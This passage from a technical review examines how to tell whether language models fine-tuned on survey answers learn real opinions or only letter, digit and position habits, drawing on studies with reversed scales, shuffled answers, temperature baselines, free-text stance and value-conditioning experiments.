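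A positive τ could mean that a model wants strong evidence before it approves an action, or that it likes to answer "No". Dong and colleagues separated the two by also asking whether the action was unwise, whether the person should avoid it, and whether it was a mistake. In these versions, "No" expresses approval. After converting all answers into approval or disapproval, they write

```
τ(original wording) = threshold + preference for "No"
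τ(reversed wording) = threshold − preference for "No"
```

The average of the two values gives the threshold, and half their difference gives the preference. Two models with almost the same τ turned out to be very different:

| Model | τ, original wording | Threshold on the evidence | Preference for "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| gemma-2-27b | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |

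GLM-4-32B mostly answered "No" both when asked whether an action was wise and when asked whether it was unwise, so it looked cautious in the first wording and permissive in the second. Gemma-2-27b consistently disapproved, usually denying that an action was wise and agreeing that it was unwise. Of the 16 models tested, GLM-4-32B and three Qwen3.5 models appeared cautious because they tended to answer "No". The other 12 remained cautious after the results were corrected for this tendency.

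Rephrasing the question without reversing it would not have revealed this. With five rewordings in which "Yes" still meant approval, τ stayed positive in at least 15 of the 16 models. The reversed wordings, however, gave noisier results. A model that overlooks the "un" in "unwise" would also repeat its answer, so its misreading would look like a preference for a word.

These models were not tuned on opinions. Opinion questions have no evidence score, so an experimenter can't calculate a threshold for them in the same way, but the same arithmetic works on rates of agreement. Suppose a model agrees with 20% of statements that favour public spending and with 25% of their negations. Rejecting a negation counts as support, so its support is 20% in one wording and 75% in the other. The average is 47.5%, close to an even split, and half the difference, 27.5 points, measures the model's leaning towards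 disagreement. If the model had agreed with 80% of the negations, its support would be 20% in both wordings, as we would expect if its answers reflected a stance on spending.

### Reverse-keyed items and a scoring error

Questionnaires often guard against agreement bias by including reverse-keyed items, statements where agreeing expresses the opposite attitude to agreeing with the others. A questionnaire about attitudes to change at work might include both "Change usually improves my work" and the reverse-keyed "Change usually makes my work harder". Before adding up the scores, a researcher has to convert the reverse-keyed answers, which on a 1–5 scale means subtracting each one from 6. Forgetting this step can make people and models seem to differ when they don't.

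*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audited 37 language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. The models answered 68 questions, 13 of them reverse-keyed, as Lithuanian employees whose profiles were in the prompt, and the audit compared their answers with those of 263 real employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) report in their follow-up study, *Probable but Not Valid*, that the first version of the audit compared converted human answers with unconverted model answers. A later version corrects this.

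The example below shows what such an error does when a person answers 4 to the ordinary item about change and 2 to the reverse-keyed one.

| Respondent | Ordinary item | Reverse-keyed item, as answered | Reverse-keyed item, correctly scored | Reverse-keyed item, with models left unconverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Model that answers exactly like the person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
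| Model that always agrees | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The error makes the model that gave the same answers as the person appear wrong by two points, and the model that ignored the wording appear to match perfectly. It therefore gives better scores to models with the agreement bias that reverse-keyed items are meant to detect. It also distorts the correlations between items, because reverse-keyed items seem to correlate negatively with the others in the models' answers but positively in the human answers.

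Correcting the audit changed the ranking of the language models but not the main conclusion that their answers could not replace human survey data. The other revision to the overall scoring affected only the statistical baselines, so the new ranking must have come from the change to the reverse-keyed items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also corrected an index of agreement, which had measured how consistently a model treated the two kinds of item instead of how readily it agreed.

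It is unclear whether language models generally have an agreement bias. *Framing the Narrative* cites work that documents one, while Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite a study in which models did not show the human pattern of agreement bias. The models in their audits were not fine-tuned on the survey, so their results can't show whether training on Likert answers creates one.

To train a model to have a favourable attitude to change, a researcher would need to set the target answer to 5 for the ordinary items and 1 for the reverse-keyed ones. If the researcher mistakenly set it to 5 for all of them, the training would teach the model to agree with everything.

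### Reversed wording after fine-tuning

Dong and colleagues tested reversal on models fine-tuned to give different answers, though the questions were still about tools. They made a temporary copy of each model more likely to say "Yes" by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They then used LoRA to train the original model on 940 questions to match the copy's next-token probabilities at the answer position. This resembles fine-tuning a model on distributions of opinion answers, since the loss covers only the answer token.

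They tested four models trained in this way on new questions, using the original wording and three reversed wordings. A greater willingness to approve of actions should raise approval in all four, while a preference for the word "Yes" should raise it in the original and lower it in the reversed wordings. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Approval, original wording | Approval, reversed wording | Change shared by both wordings | Change due to preferring "Yes" |
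|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +30 | −11 | +9 | +20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +7 | −3 | +2 | +5 |
| gemma-3-12b | +9 | −11 | −1 | +10 |
| Mistral-24B | +21 | −3 | +9 | +12 |

In all four models, most of the change was a preference for "Yes". Qwen3-8B's approval rose 30 points in the original wording, but only about 9 points of that rise held up in both wordings. The method for making the temporary copies may have contributed. The added vector came from the difference between the model's activations on questions it answered "Yes" and those it answered "No", so it could easily have included a preference for the word itself.

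The training also affected tasks with no "Yes" to prefer, such as choosing between four possible replies to a user. To test whether a word preference could explain this, Dong and colleagues trained two of the models to match a copy whose only change was a higher score for "Yes". This had little effect on gemma-3-12b's behaviour in these tasks, but it moved Qwen3-8B's half to three-quarters as far as the original training had. So in some models, training that only favours one answer word can change behaviour in other formats, and such a change isn't conclusive evidence that the model learned the intended content.

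None of these studies reverses the scale for a model trained on opinions. Cao and colleagues' shuffle test used an opinion-tuned model, but it doesn't separate reversal from other changes of order. A direct test would ask the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, with the scale in both directions. Suppose the training answers on a four-point scale average 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%. A model that had learned only these frequencies would give the same percentages to the same digits after a reversal. Put back in the original order of the answers, its percentages would be 5%, 15%, 25% and 55%. The Wasserstein distance from the original would be 1.6 steps, out of a possible 3. A model that followed the content would have a distance near zero, or near whatever shift people show when they see the reversed scale. If the distance were small before fine-tuning and large afterwards, the training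 would be the likely cause.

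## Paraphrased questions, new questions and new topics

An experimenter can also keep the answer options and change the question, either slightly, by rewording a question from the training data, or more substantially, by using a poll on another subject. As the test questions become less like the training questions, fewer shortcuts can explain a good score, but some shortcuts work equally well no matter how different the questions are.

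### What each test excludes

Suppose again that a researcher has trained a model to favour public spending. A paraphrase of the education item might ask whether Washington should put more money into schools, and a new item on the same topic might be about railways. A poll on gun laws would be a new topic, where knowing which option means more spending doesn't help. A poll written by a different organisation may also use different scales and phrasing.

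| Test | What success can exclude | What can still explain success |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of a trained item | A letter memorised for the exact wording | A letter memorised for a looser cue (such as any mention of education), a label or position preference, a format-bound stance |
| New item on the same topic | Memorised letters | A label or position preference if some letters are right more often, a format-bound stance |
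| New topic or survey | Memorised letters and knowledge limited to the trained topic | A label or position preference if the options follow a similar order, a format-bound stance |

None of the three tests can distinguish a stance tied to the question format from a general one. A rule that ignores the question can also carry over to a new topic, so to interpret a good score, the experimenter needs to know how well such a rule would do on the same questions.

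### Paraphrases of trained questions

In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) ran a paraphrase test on models fine-tuned on answer distributions. They used 20 questions from each of five surveys, including the European Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Each prompt describes a respondent's background and asks for the label of one option, such as a score from 0 to 10. GPT-5 wrote four paraphrases of the prompts, and the researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) to measure how much the answers differed between versions.

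The average divergence between a model's answers to differently worded versions of a question was 0.0126 without fine-tuning and 0.0009 after fine-tuning the answer tokens, so the tuned models hardly depended on the exact wording. However, this measure only compares a model's answers with each other, so a model that gave the same distribution whatever the question would get a perfect score of zero. In this part of the study, the researchers adapt a model to a single target question using other people's answers to it, so the model does not need the question's text to predict the answers.

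Wording was also a minor source of error before fine-tuning. The models' divergence from the human answers was then above 0.2, many times the divergence between paraphrases. Fine-tuning reduced the divergence from the human answers to 0.012–0.013, about the same as the 0.012 that Huang and colleagues got by using the training sample itself as the prediction. We would expect this result from a model that had only memorised the sample's distributions.

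### New questions

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on Cao and colleagues' World Values Survey data, split in the same way into familiar and new questions and countries. The table gives the JSD between the models' answers and the human answers before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Trained questions, new countries | New questions, trained countries | New questions, new countries |
|---|---|---|---|
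| Qwen3-4B | 0.355 → 0.219 | 0.417 → 0.244 | 0.361 → 0.197 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.317 → 0.179 | 0.342 → 0.200 | 0.281 → 0.185 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.232 → 0.142 | 0.251 → 0.230 | 0.241 → 0.227 |

Llama3-8B's error fell by 39% on the trained questions, but only by 8% and 6% on the new ones, so most of what it learned seems to have been specific to the trained questions. The two Qwen models improved by 34–45% in every column. They started with much larger errors. A general correction, such as spreading probability more evenly over the options, could have removed much of that error on any question, whereas Llama3-8B had less error of this kind to remove.

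Suh et al. and Cao et al. use the method in the table. Huang et al. propose adding a second stage, which trains the model on how answers shift between groups that differ in one respect, such as whether they live in a town or in the country. The second stage lowered Llama3-8B's error on new questions from 0.230 to 0.207.

With both stages, updating only the last layer of Qwen3-4B and its output layer worked almost as well as updating the whole model. The Wasserstein distance in the transfer tests was 0.058, compared with 0.055 for the whole model. Apparently, the earlier layers already computed most of the necessary information, and the training changed how the model converted it into an answer label. The result is compatible with both a letter habit and better use of what the model had already learned about public opinion.

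In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried to change a model's own values. They wrote 594 statements that each express one of ten basic values, such as achievement or security. They put the statements into several differently worded requests for a rating from 1 to 6, which gave 16,000 examples. To make a model value achievement less, they set the target to 1 for every achievement statement and kept the model's original ratings for the other nine values.

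Nie and colleagues report that training changed the ratings of held-out statements, which rules out memorised ratings. The test reused the training templates, so it does not show how the models would respond to a newly worded request. They also measure how far the ratings for the other nine values drift. This would reveal a model that answers 1 to everything, but not one that has learned to answer 1 whenever a statement is about achievement. In the template they print as an example, 1 is the low end of the scale, so a model that had learned this rule would give the same answer as one that really valued achievement less. Reversing the scale would distinguish the two.

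### New polls and another survey organisation

The largest test of new questions comes from Suh and colleagues. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains about 70,000 pairs of a question and a group's answers. They used LoRA to train the base models Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's. This trains the model in the same way as the cross-entropy loss for distributions, because the two losses differ only by the entropy of the human answers, which doesn't depend on the model.

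The test questions were the 500 in OpinionQA and 133 from the 2022 General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Pew sometimes asks nearly the same question in several polls, so Suh and colleagues searched for training questions that had the same meaning as an OpinionQA question. They compared the questions' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and checked the most similar pairs by hand.

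The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers. The prompting figures are for the best of four methods. Three of these describe the group in different ways, and the fourth adds five example questions with their answer distributions.

| Source of the answers | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split over the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompting → fine-tuned | 0.173 → 0.106 | 0.206 → 0.121 |
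| Llama-2-13B, prompting → fine-tuned | 0.170 → 0.102 | 0.194 → 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B, prompting → fine-tuned | 0.153 → 0.096 | 0.175 → 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompting → fine-tuned | 0.138 → 0.094 | 0.160 → 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Suh and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32–46% on OpinionQA and by 39–42% on the General Social Survey, compared with the best baselines. The averages in the table give 32–40% and 34–42%. Either way, the improvement is about as large on the General Social Survey's questions as on Pew's.

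Memorised letters can't explain this. A more even spread of answers can't explain it alone either, because a perfectly even split has a much larger error than the fine-tuned models. Always predicting each letter's average share could beat an even split if both surveys tend to put popular answers in similar positions, but Suh and colleagues do not report how well that rule would do.

The results were different for Llama-2-7B-chat, an instruction-tuned model. Before fine-tuning, it tended to put most of its probability on one letter, such as A. Fine-tuning reduced its distance from 0.308 to 0.109 on OpinionQA and from 0.383 to 0.148 on the General Social Survey. Replacing its original answers with an even split would have achieved 65% of the improvement on OpinionQA and 74% on the General Social Survey. A large gain in a model that began with a strong letter preference may therefore be weak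 evidence that it has learned about opinions.

The results by poll give a rough idea of how the improvement depends on the topic. The three smaller models' errors fell by 24–30% on Pew's gun questions, though none of the training polls was mainly about guns. They fell by 54–67% on questions about trust in science, a subject close to that of one training poll. But two of the three models improved by less than 10% on questions about privacy, even though one training poll was about Americans and their data.

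The best evidence that the models use the content of the prompt comes from changing the group it names. Suh and colleagues named one level of education in the prompt and compared the predictions with the real answers of people at another level. The predictions of the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B fitted less well the further apart the two levels were, just as real people's answers differ more between levels that are further apart. The model did not show this pattern before fine-tuning. Applying the same correction to every prompt can't produce the pattern, but a model could produce some of it by learning that certain groups choose certain letters more often.

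### How much can flattening achieve?

Jo includes a comparison that most of this work lacks. He trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on the distributions of answer letters in about 70% of the larger OpinionQA set, used another 15% to choose the best version of the model, and tested it on the last 15%.

For comparison, he left the original model's weights alone and adjusted its temperature, a number τ that divides the score z of every answer letter before the softmax:

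```
P(k) = exp(zₖ / τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ / τ)
```

A temperature above 1 moves probability from the likely letters to the unlikely ones without changing how the letters rank. If a model gives the four options of the education question 80%, 10%, 7% and 3%, a temperature of 2 changes these to 54%, 19%, 16% and 11%. The Wasserstein distance from the human answers (53.8%, 34.0%, 8.2% and 3.9%) falls from 0.29 to 0.21 scale steps, although the model has learned nothing about education or the public.

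Jo chose the temperature that worked best on the training questions and applied it to every question. He also tried choosing the best temperature for each question, which requires knowing the human answers in advance.

| Method | Mean Wasserstein distance | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 | All |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 | All |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 | All |
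| Fine-tuned model | 0.12 | Training |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.13 | Test |

Fine-tuning lowered the distance by 0.09 on the test questions, and a single temperature adjustment achieved 0.05 of this reduction, so over half the gain was available without learning anything about the content of the questions. The proportion is approximate because the figures are rounded, and because the first two cover all the questions while the 0.13 covers only the test set.

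The remaining gain of 0.04 could reflect better knowledge of public opinion, or the model may have learned the average share of each letter, which the temperature adjustment can't do because it never reorders the letters. The model may also have learned to recognise which questions divide people. The question-by-question temperatures reached 0.11 while keeping the original model's ranking of the options, so getting the spread right for each question could be enough to match the fine-tuned model. A model would have to read the question to do this, but it wouldn't need to know which side most people take.

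Untuned models often give answers that vary too little. Skobelev and colleagues compared how often two answers from a model match with how often the answers of two people from the same group match. For three of their four untuned models, the typical ratio of the model's rate to the human rate was between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the model and survey. After about 3,000 training examples, it was within 10% of the human level for all four models on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on answer letters therefore corrects the spread of answers early, and this correction alone can make a model look more human. The researchers tested the models on held-out respondents, so the result does not show how the models would do on new questions.

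### New topics, exams and open questions

Jo then trained separate models on single topics and tested them on others. The eight topics included religion, gender, politics, technology and COVID-19, with additional Pew questions from 2016 to 2020. Fine-tuning improved the match with human answers for all but one combination of training and test topic. The largest improvements were for models trained on COVID-19 and tested on trust in institutions, trained on politics and tested on trust, and trained on technology and tested on the culture surrounding it.

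Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely the topics are related. The three largest improvements support this, since attitudes to the pandemic and to politics are plausibly linked to trust. But if the original model's answer distributions were too narrow on every topic, learning to flatten them on one would help on all the others. The near-universal improvement may therefore come from flattening, and related topics may add to it in some cases. Applying the best temperature from the training topic to each test topic would show how much the content contributed, but the cross-topic results lack this comparison.

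The model trained on all topics also got worse at MMLU, the exam-style benchmark. In nearly all of the 15 subjects in Jo's chart, accuracy fell and the answer letters became more evenly probable. Flattening would explain the more even probabilities but not the loss of accuracy, because it leaves the most probable letter unchanged. Fine-tuning must also have changed the ranking of the letters on questions unrelated to opinions. Jo suggests that training on letters confused the model about letters in general. A preference for the letters that are common in survey answers would have this effect, and one could test for it by comparing accuracy on questions whose right answer is A, B, C or D.

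Results from a second model give this suggestion some support. Jo trained it on questions from the quiz show *Family Feud*, such as "Name something you read besides books", with words as the targets, and its accuracy on MMLU went up. But the quiz questions also contain more general knowledge than opinion polls do, so the type of target may not be the only reason for the difference.

Finally, Jo put eight open questions to the opinion-tuned model and the original, and collected 100 replies to each question from each model. He saw no difference between them. He considers this unsurprising because the training affected only the choice of letters. The result is also what we would expect if the training had changed only survey answers.

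The check is too limited to establish that. Only two of the eight prompts were about policy, one on the death penalty and one on universal healthcare, and the rest included requests for a joke and the capital of France. Jo looked for general trends and did not score the replies for the position they took. The training also aimed to make the model match a distribution of answers, so even if it fully succeeded, the 100 replies on the death penalty would divide roughly as the public does rather than all argue for one side. A moderate shift toward that split is easy to miss when reading. The check could detect some large changes, since it showed that the model trained on *Family Feud* cut about a third of its stories short and left out the punchlines of its jokes.

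### Reassigning the answers

A stricter control is to fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same questions, with the answers randomly shuffled among them. The education question might get the answers to a question about gun ownership. The second copy gets the same prompts, the same letters in the same proportions and the same amount of training, but it can't learn how people answer a particular question.

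On new questions, the best this copy can do is to predict the average distribution p̄, whatever the question. A model trained on the real pairs could at best predict each question's own distribution p_q. Writing H for entropy, the lowest possible losses are

```
answers reassigned:  H(p̄)
real answers:        average of H(p_q)
difference:          average of KL(p_q ‖ p̄)
```

The difference measures how much a model can gain from reading the questions. Any improvement of the control over the original model comes from learning the format, the spread and the letter frequencies. If the model trained on real answers does no better than the control on new questions, there is no evidence that it learned anything about the questions' content.

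The researcher should swap answers only between questions with the same number of options and, if the prompts name a group, only within that group. The test questions must be new, because both copies of the model can memorise their training answers.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, ran this control on a task that did not involve opinions. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write better code and used it as the teacher. They then had the teacher choose between two ordinary words, such as "tie" and "jacket", on 5,664 prompts where the original model had almost no preference. They trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the teacher's one-word answers.

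The student solved 51.2% of the problems in a coding test, although its training data contained no code. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the teacher's choices between the prompts, the score was 46.2%. With a stricter shuffle, which kept exactly the same words and matched how often the answers departed from the original model's choices, the score was 45.9%. That is 5.3 points lower than with the real pairs (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 9.6). The difference must therefore come from which word went with which prompt, rather than from word frequencies or practice with the format.

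The experiment also varied the share of correct pairs while keeping the set of words the same, and the student's changes resembled the teacher's more closely as that share rose. An opinion researcher could grade the control in the same way, by reassigning a quarter, half or all of the answers and checking whether accuracy on new questions falls steadily.

Neither Suh and colleagues nor Jo reports such a control. Nie and colleagues use a related one, a second copy of the model trained on the same prompts with all the model's original ratings unchanged. Comparing this copy with the one trained on a changed value removes the effect of practising the survey format, but not the effect of letter or digit frequencies, because the copy with the changed value is trained on more 1s. Reassigning the ratings between statements would keep the number of 1s the same.

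A check that takes less compute and needs no second model is to score the best question-blind rule on the test questions. For each number of options, this rule predicts the average distribution of the training answers.

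## Removing the answer options: explanations, judgments and free text

When a prompt has no answer options, a habit of choosing certain letters, digits or positions can't affect the reply. If an opinion-tuned model argues for school spending when a user asks about it in ordinary prose, the training changed more than its survey answers. It is harder to interpret a model that chooses the trained letter but writes something quite different in prose, because models without opinion training also show this mismatch.

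### Letters and text in untuned models

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared two ways of reading a model's answer to the same multiple-choice prompt. They gave six instruction-tuned models 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, each in ten option orders. The first method took the most probable answer label at the first token. The second used a classifier to match the model's written reply to an option or a refusal. The classifier agreed with human labels on 99% of the replies used to test it.

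The first-token reading and the written answer differed on 66.2% of questions for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13.3% for Llama2-70b-Chat. Refusals were a major cause, and Llama2-7b-Chat refused to answer about half the questions. But many mismatches did not involve a refusal. When the instructions contained a sample question with "Answer: C", the first-token reading for Llama2-70b-Chat was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

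Fine-tuning on answer letters would close this gap almost automatically. If the target is a letter followed by an end marker, the model learns to reply with only the letter, so the two readings have to agree. Their agreement after training therefore shows only that the model learned the format. To find out more, an experimenter has to remove the options from the prompt.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared multiple-choice and free-text answers to the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 political statements with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They first asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct to choose an option for each statement, using ten wordings of the request. They then removed the options and asked the models to take a clear stance in a text such as a blog post or an opinion piece, again using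 ten versions of the request. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels in at least 99% of the cases the researchers checked.

GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements when it had answer options but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing with options to agreeing in free text on any statement. This one-sided pattern could come from a tendency to agree in questionnaires or a tendency to disagree in opinion pieces. Röttger and colleagues did not vary the order of the options, so the models may also have favoured the labels or positions of the "agree" answers.

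The free text was not stable either. GPT-3.5 agreed with a statement in one text and disagreed with it in another for 13 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so for 10. With multiple-choice answers, rewording the request produced such contradictions on 23 statements for GPT-3.5 and 14 for Mistral. If an experiment compares one letter with one essay, some of the disagreements will therefore not be caused by the format.

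### The method of collecting answers

More recent evidence suggests that some of the gap comes from how researchers read the letters. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a survey answer from ten open-weight models in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, using 32 million answers to questions from four American and German surveys. The models were not fine-tuned on the surveys and had to predict real people's answers from short profiles, so the results concern simulated respondents, not the models' own positions.

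Some methods read the probabilities of the first token. Others made the model write its choice in a fixed format that allowed only valid answers. The open methods let the model reply freely, then had the same model classify its reply. The researchers also presented the options with and without letters, in forward and reverse order. They measured agreement across these four versions with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

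| Method | Models with 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Written choice from valid answers | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free reply, then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

For the larger models, the first-token method gave much less stable answers than the other two. The same model can therefore look highly sensitive to layout when an experimenter reads its first token but fairly consistent when it writes out its choice. First-token answers also tended to match real respondents' answers less closely.

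On three of the four surveys, however, letting the model write a choice from the valid answers improved the match with individual respondents slightly more than letting it reply freely. So when the letter and the prose differ, an experimenter can't assume that the prose is the model's real answer and the letter is an artefact.

These results matter for studies that compare a model before and after opinion fine-tuning. An untuned model often starts its reply with something other than a letter, so the first token may be a poor measure of its answer. After fine-tuning on letters, the answer is normally in the first token. Part of an apparent gain in accuracy may therefore arise because the measurement method suits the tuned model better. Measuring the untuned model by its written choice as well would show how large this part is.

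### Other explanations of a gap

At least three things besides a letter or position shortcut could explain a gap after opinion fine-tuning. One is that the model learned a stance it expresses only in the multiple-choice format. It would still express that stance if the options were shuffled or the scale reversed, but not if the options were removed.

Models can also be reluctant to state opinions. Developers often train chat models to stay neutral on controversial subjects, and a prompt that demands a single letter leaves little room for neutrality. Röttger and colleagues used prompts that did not force a choice and examined 100 replies in which models had picked none of the four answers. In 95 of these, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, yet 22 of the 100 argued for one side. A researcher who counts every reply with a disclaimer as "no opinion" would miss a change in the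 arguments that follow the disclaimer.

The measure of stance in text may also be too weak. Suppose a classifier labels each essay as supporting or opposing public spending and is right with probability a, whichever side the essay takes. If the true share of supporting essays is s, the measured share is

```
measured share = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)
               = (2a − 1) × s + (1 − a)
```

The measured change in s is therefore the true change multiplied by 2a − 1. At 80% accuracy, a true increase of 45 points is measured as 27 points. Small samples also add noise. With 100 replies from each model, as in Jo's check of free answers, the difference between two shares near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

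The table shows how results from other tests could help distinguish these explanations. It assumes that the model gives the trained answers on ordinary survey questions and that its symbol binding is good.

| Explanation of the gap | When the options are shuffled | In free text |
|---|---|---|
| Label or position shortcut | The chosen content changes | The same views as before training |
| Format-bound stance | The chosen content stays the same | The same views as before training |
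| Reluctance to state opinions | The chosen content stays the same | Disclaimers, with the trained view appearing when the prompt asks for one side |
| Weak measure of stance | The chosen content stays the same | A change that careful human readers can find but the score misses |

Since untuned models already have a gap between letter answers and prose, it is more useful to measure how much each kind of answer changed during training. Suppose a model favours more spending in 50% of its letter answers and 40% of its essays before training, and in 95% and 45% afterwards. The gap grew from 10 points to 50 because the letter answers moved by 45 points and the essays by only 5, so about a ninth of the change carried over into the essays. Repeating the measurements on a copy trained with reassigned answers would show how much of those 5 points came from fine-tuning in general.

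### From value ratings to moral judgments

Nie and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on whether training on survey answers changes behaviour elsewhere. To lower one of the ten values at a time in Falcon3 7B, LLaMA3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they set its ratings to 1 in the training data. They compared the results with a control model trained on unchanged ratings.

On held-out statements, the ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.26 points for Falcon3, 2.39 for LLaMA3.1 and 2.57 for Qwen3. The ratings for the other nine values moved by 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18 points. A general habit of answering 1 can't explain this, but a habit of answering 1 for one subject could, because the templates and the direction of the scale were the same as in training.

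For the next test, Nie and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone just out of debt refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. A person who cares strongly about security would probably defend the refusal, while a person who cares little about security might condemn it. GPT-4o labelled each post with its central value and the predicted verdicts of people strongly and weakly committed to that value. Two human annotators scored 290 of the labels, giving averages of 4.10 out of 5 for the value and 4.38 for the verdicts.

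The model had three possible verdicts: in the wrong, not in the wrong, or neutral. Nie and colleagues computed the probability of each and compared the trained model with the control:

```
gain = Σ w × (probability in trained model − probability in control)
```

The weight w is 1 for the verdict expected from a weak commitment, −1 for the verdict expected from a strong commitment, and 0.5 for the remaining verdict. Because the first two weights differ by 2, moving probability from the "strong" to the "weak" verdict raises the gain by twice the amount moved. A gain of 18.5% could therefore mean that about 9 percentage points of probability moved.

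| Value trained down | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.51% | 25.62% | 8.72% |
| Achievement | 13.66% | 19.21% | 39.58% |
| Power | −0.87% | 7.43% | 5.35% |
| Security | 10.64% | 12.35% | 60.66% |
| Conformity | −3.58% | −2.39% | −3.04% |
| Benevolence | 3.48% | 9.04% | 13.98% |
| Universalism | 3.62% | 8.17% | 14.55% |
| Weighted average | 5.08% | 10.58% | 18.50% |

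The table leaves out three values with very few posts. Five of the seven values had a significant positive gain in all three models. The average for Qwen3 depends heavily on Security and would be about 9.5% without it.

A habit of choosing certain digits can't directly produce these gains, because the verdicts contain no digits and were never training targets. Training on single digits also doesn't seem to have limited the effect to ratings. Nie and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which trained the models to prefer whole sentences opposing the target value to sentences affirming it. Its average gains were only 1.13%, −3.59% and 0.29%, so training on single digits transferred better than training on sentences in this comparison.

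A general change in the models' verdicts could explain part of the result. If most posts about security resemble the loan example, a model that had simply become harsher towards everyone would show a gain on them. A model that had become less certain would also show a gain wherever it previously gave most of its probability to the "strong" verdict. Running the security-trained model on posts about other values would help measure these effects.

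Nie and colleagues also trained the models in the other direction, which gives a partial check. They set the ratings for the target value to 6 instead of 1, which should make the gain negative. The average gains were negative, at −0.61%, −3.61% and −2.11%, but much smaller than the gains from training with ratings of 1. The models already rated most of the values highly, which left less room for an increase. For Security, however, the gains were slightly positive in Falcon3 and Qwen3, so Qwen3's 60.66%, the largest number in the table, has no matching change in the opposite direction.

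### Why Conformity did not carry over

Conformity is the clearest case of a change that appeared only in the survey. Ratings of held-out Conformity statements fell by 1.88 to 3.13 points, but the Reddit verdicts didn't move in the expected direction in any of the three models. Falcon3's result depends on the scoring, though. When Nie and colleagues gave the remaining verdict a weight of 0 instead of 0.5, Falcon3's gain changed from −3.58% to 1.69%.

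They suspected that the wording of the statements was responsible. About three-quarters of the Conformity statements contained words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", and only a fifth contained words of action, such as "choose" or "support". They had GPT-4o rewrite these statements in terms of what the speaker actively does, while keeping the value the same, and rewrite statements about three other values in the opposite way. For example, a sentence saying that setting one's own goals leads one to excel became a sentence about the importance of having clear goals. Then they trained the models again.

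| Value and direction of rewording | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, more active | −3.58% → 3.55% | −2.39% → 2.81% | −3.04% → 2.03% |
| Benevolence, less active | 3.48% → −0.57% | 9.04% → 1.32% | 13.98% → 10.36% |
| Universalism, less active | 3.62% → −0.22% | 8.17% → 2.16% | 14.55% → −11.76% |

The gains for Self-direction, the third of these values, also fell in all three models. This experiment is good evidence against a pure digit habit. The rewording changed only the text of the target statements and left their rating at 1, so the text must have influenced what the models learned.

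It is weaker evidence that the models came to value conformity less. GPT-4o may have changed the meaning along with the style, because a sentence about following rules can resemble one about helping others when it is rewritten as a description of active work. The transfer is also fragile, since Qwen3's gain went from 14.55% to −11.76% when the training statements described universal welfare in a less active way. A model that has a stance on universal welfare should not reverse its verdicts because of that change.

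### Choosing actions in a game

Nie and colleagues then tested the models trained on Achievement and Power in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures. At each step, the model reads a scene and chooses an action from a numbered list. Its instructions are to complete achievements and collect as many points as possible. Researchers can also count the harmful actions and the power the player gains.

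Training Achievement down lowered the game scores of all three models compared with the control, by 7.30 for Qwen3, 3.08 for LLaMA3.1 and 9.55 for Falcon3. Total harmful actions also fell in all three. Training Power down raised Qwen3's game score by 6.64 but lowered LLaMA3.1's by 2.21 and Falcon3's by 5.20. It also made some kinds of harmful action more common and others less common. Nie and colleagues point out that their Power statements were mostly about legitimate authority, wealth and recognition, which differ from the power-seeking the benchmark records.

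The digit problem also applies to the game, because the model has to reply with the number of an action, counting from 0. A model with a stronger tendency to write 1 would choose the second action more often, whatever it was, which could lower its score without any change in ambition. Achievement and Power had the same number of held-out statements, which suggests that the two training runs contained about the same number of extra 1s, so a digit habit should have affected both scores similarly. It is a poor explanation for Qwen3, whose scores moved in opposite directions, but it could account for part of the fall in the other two models. Shuffling the action numbers would be a simple way to test this.

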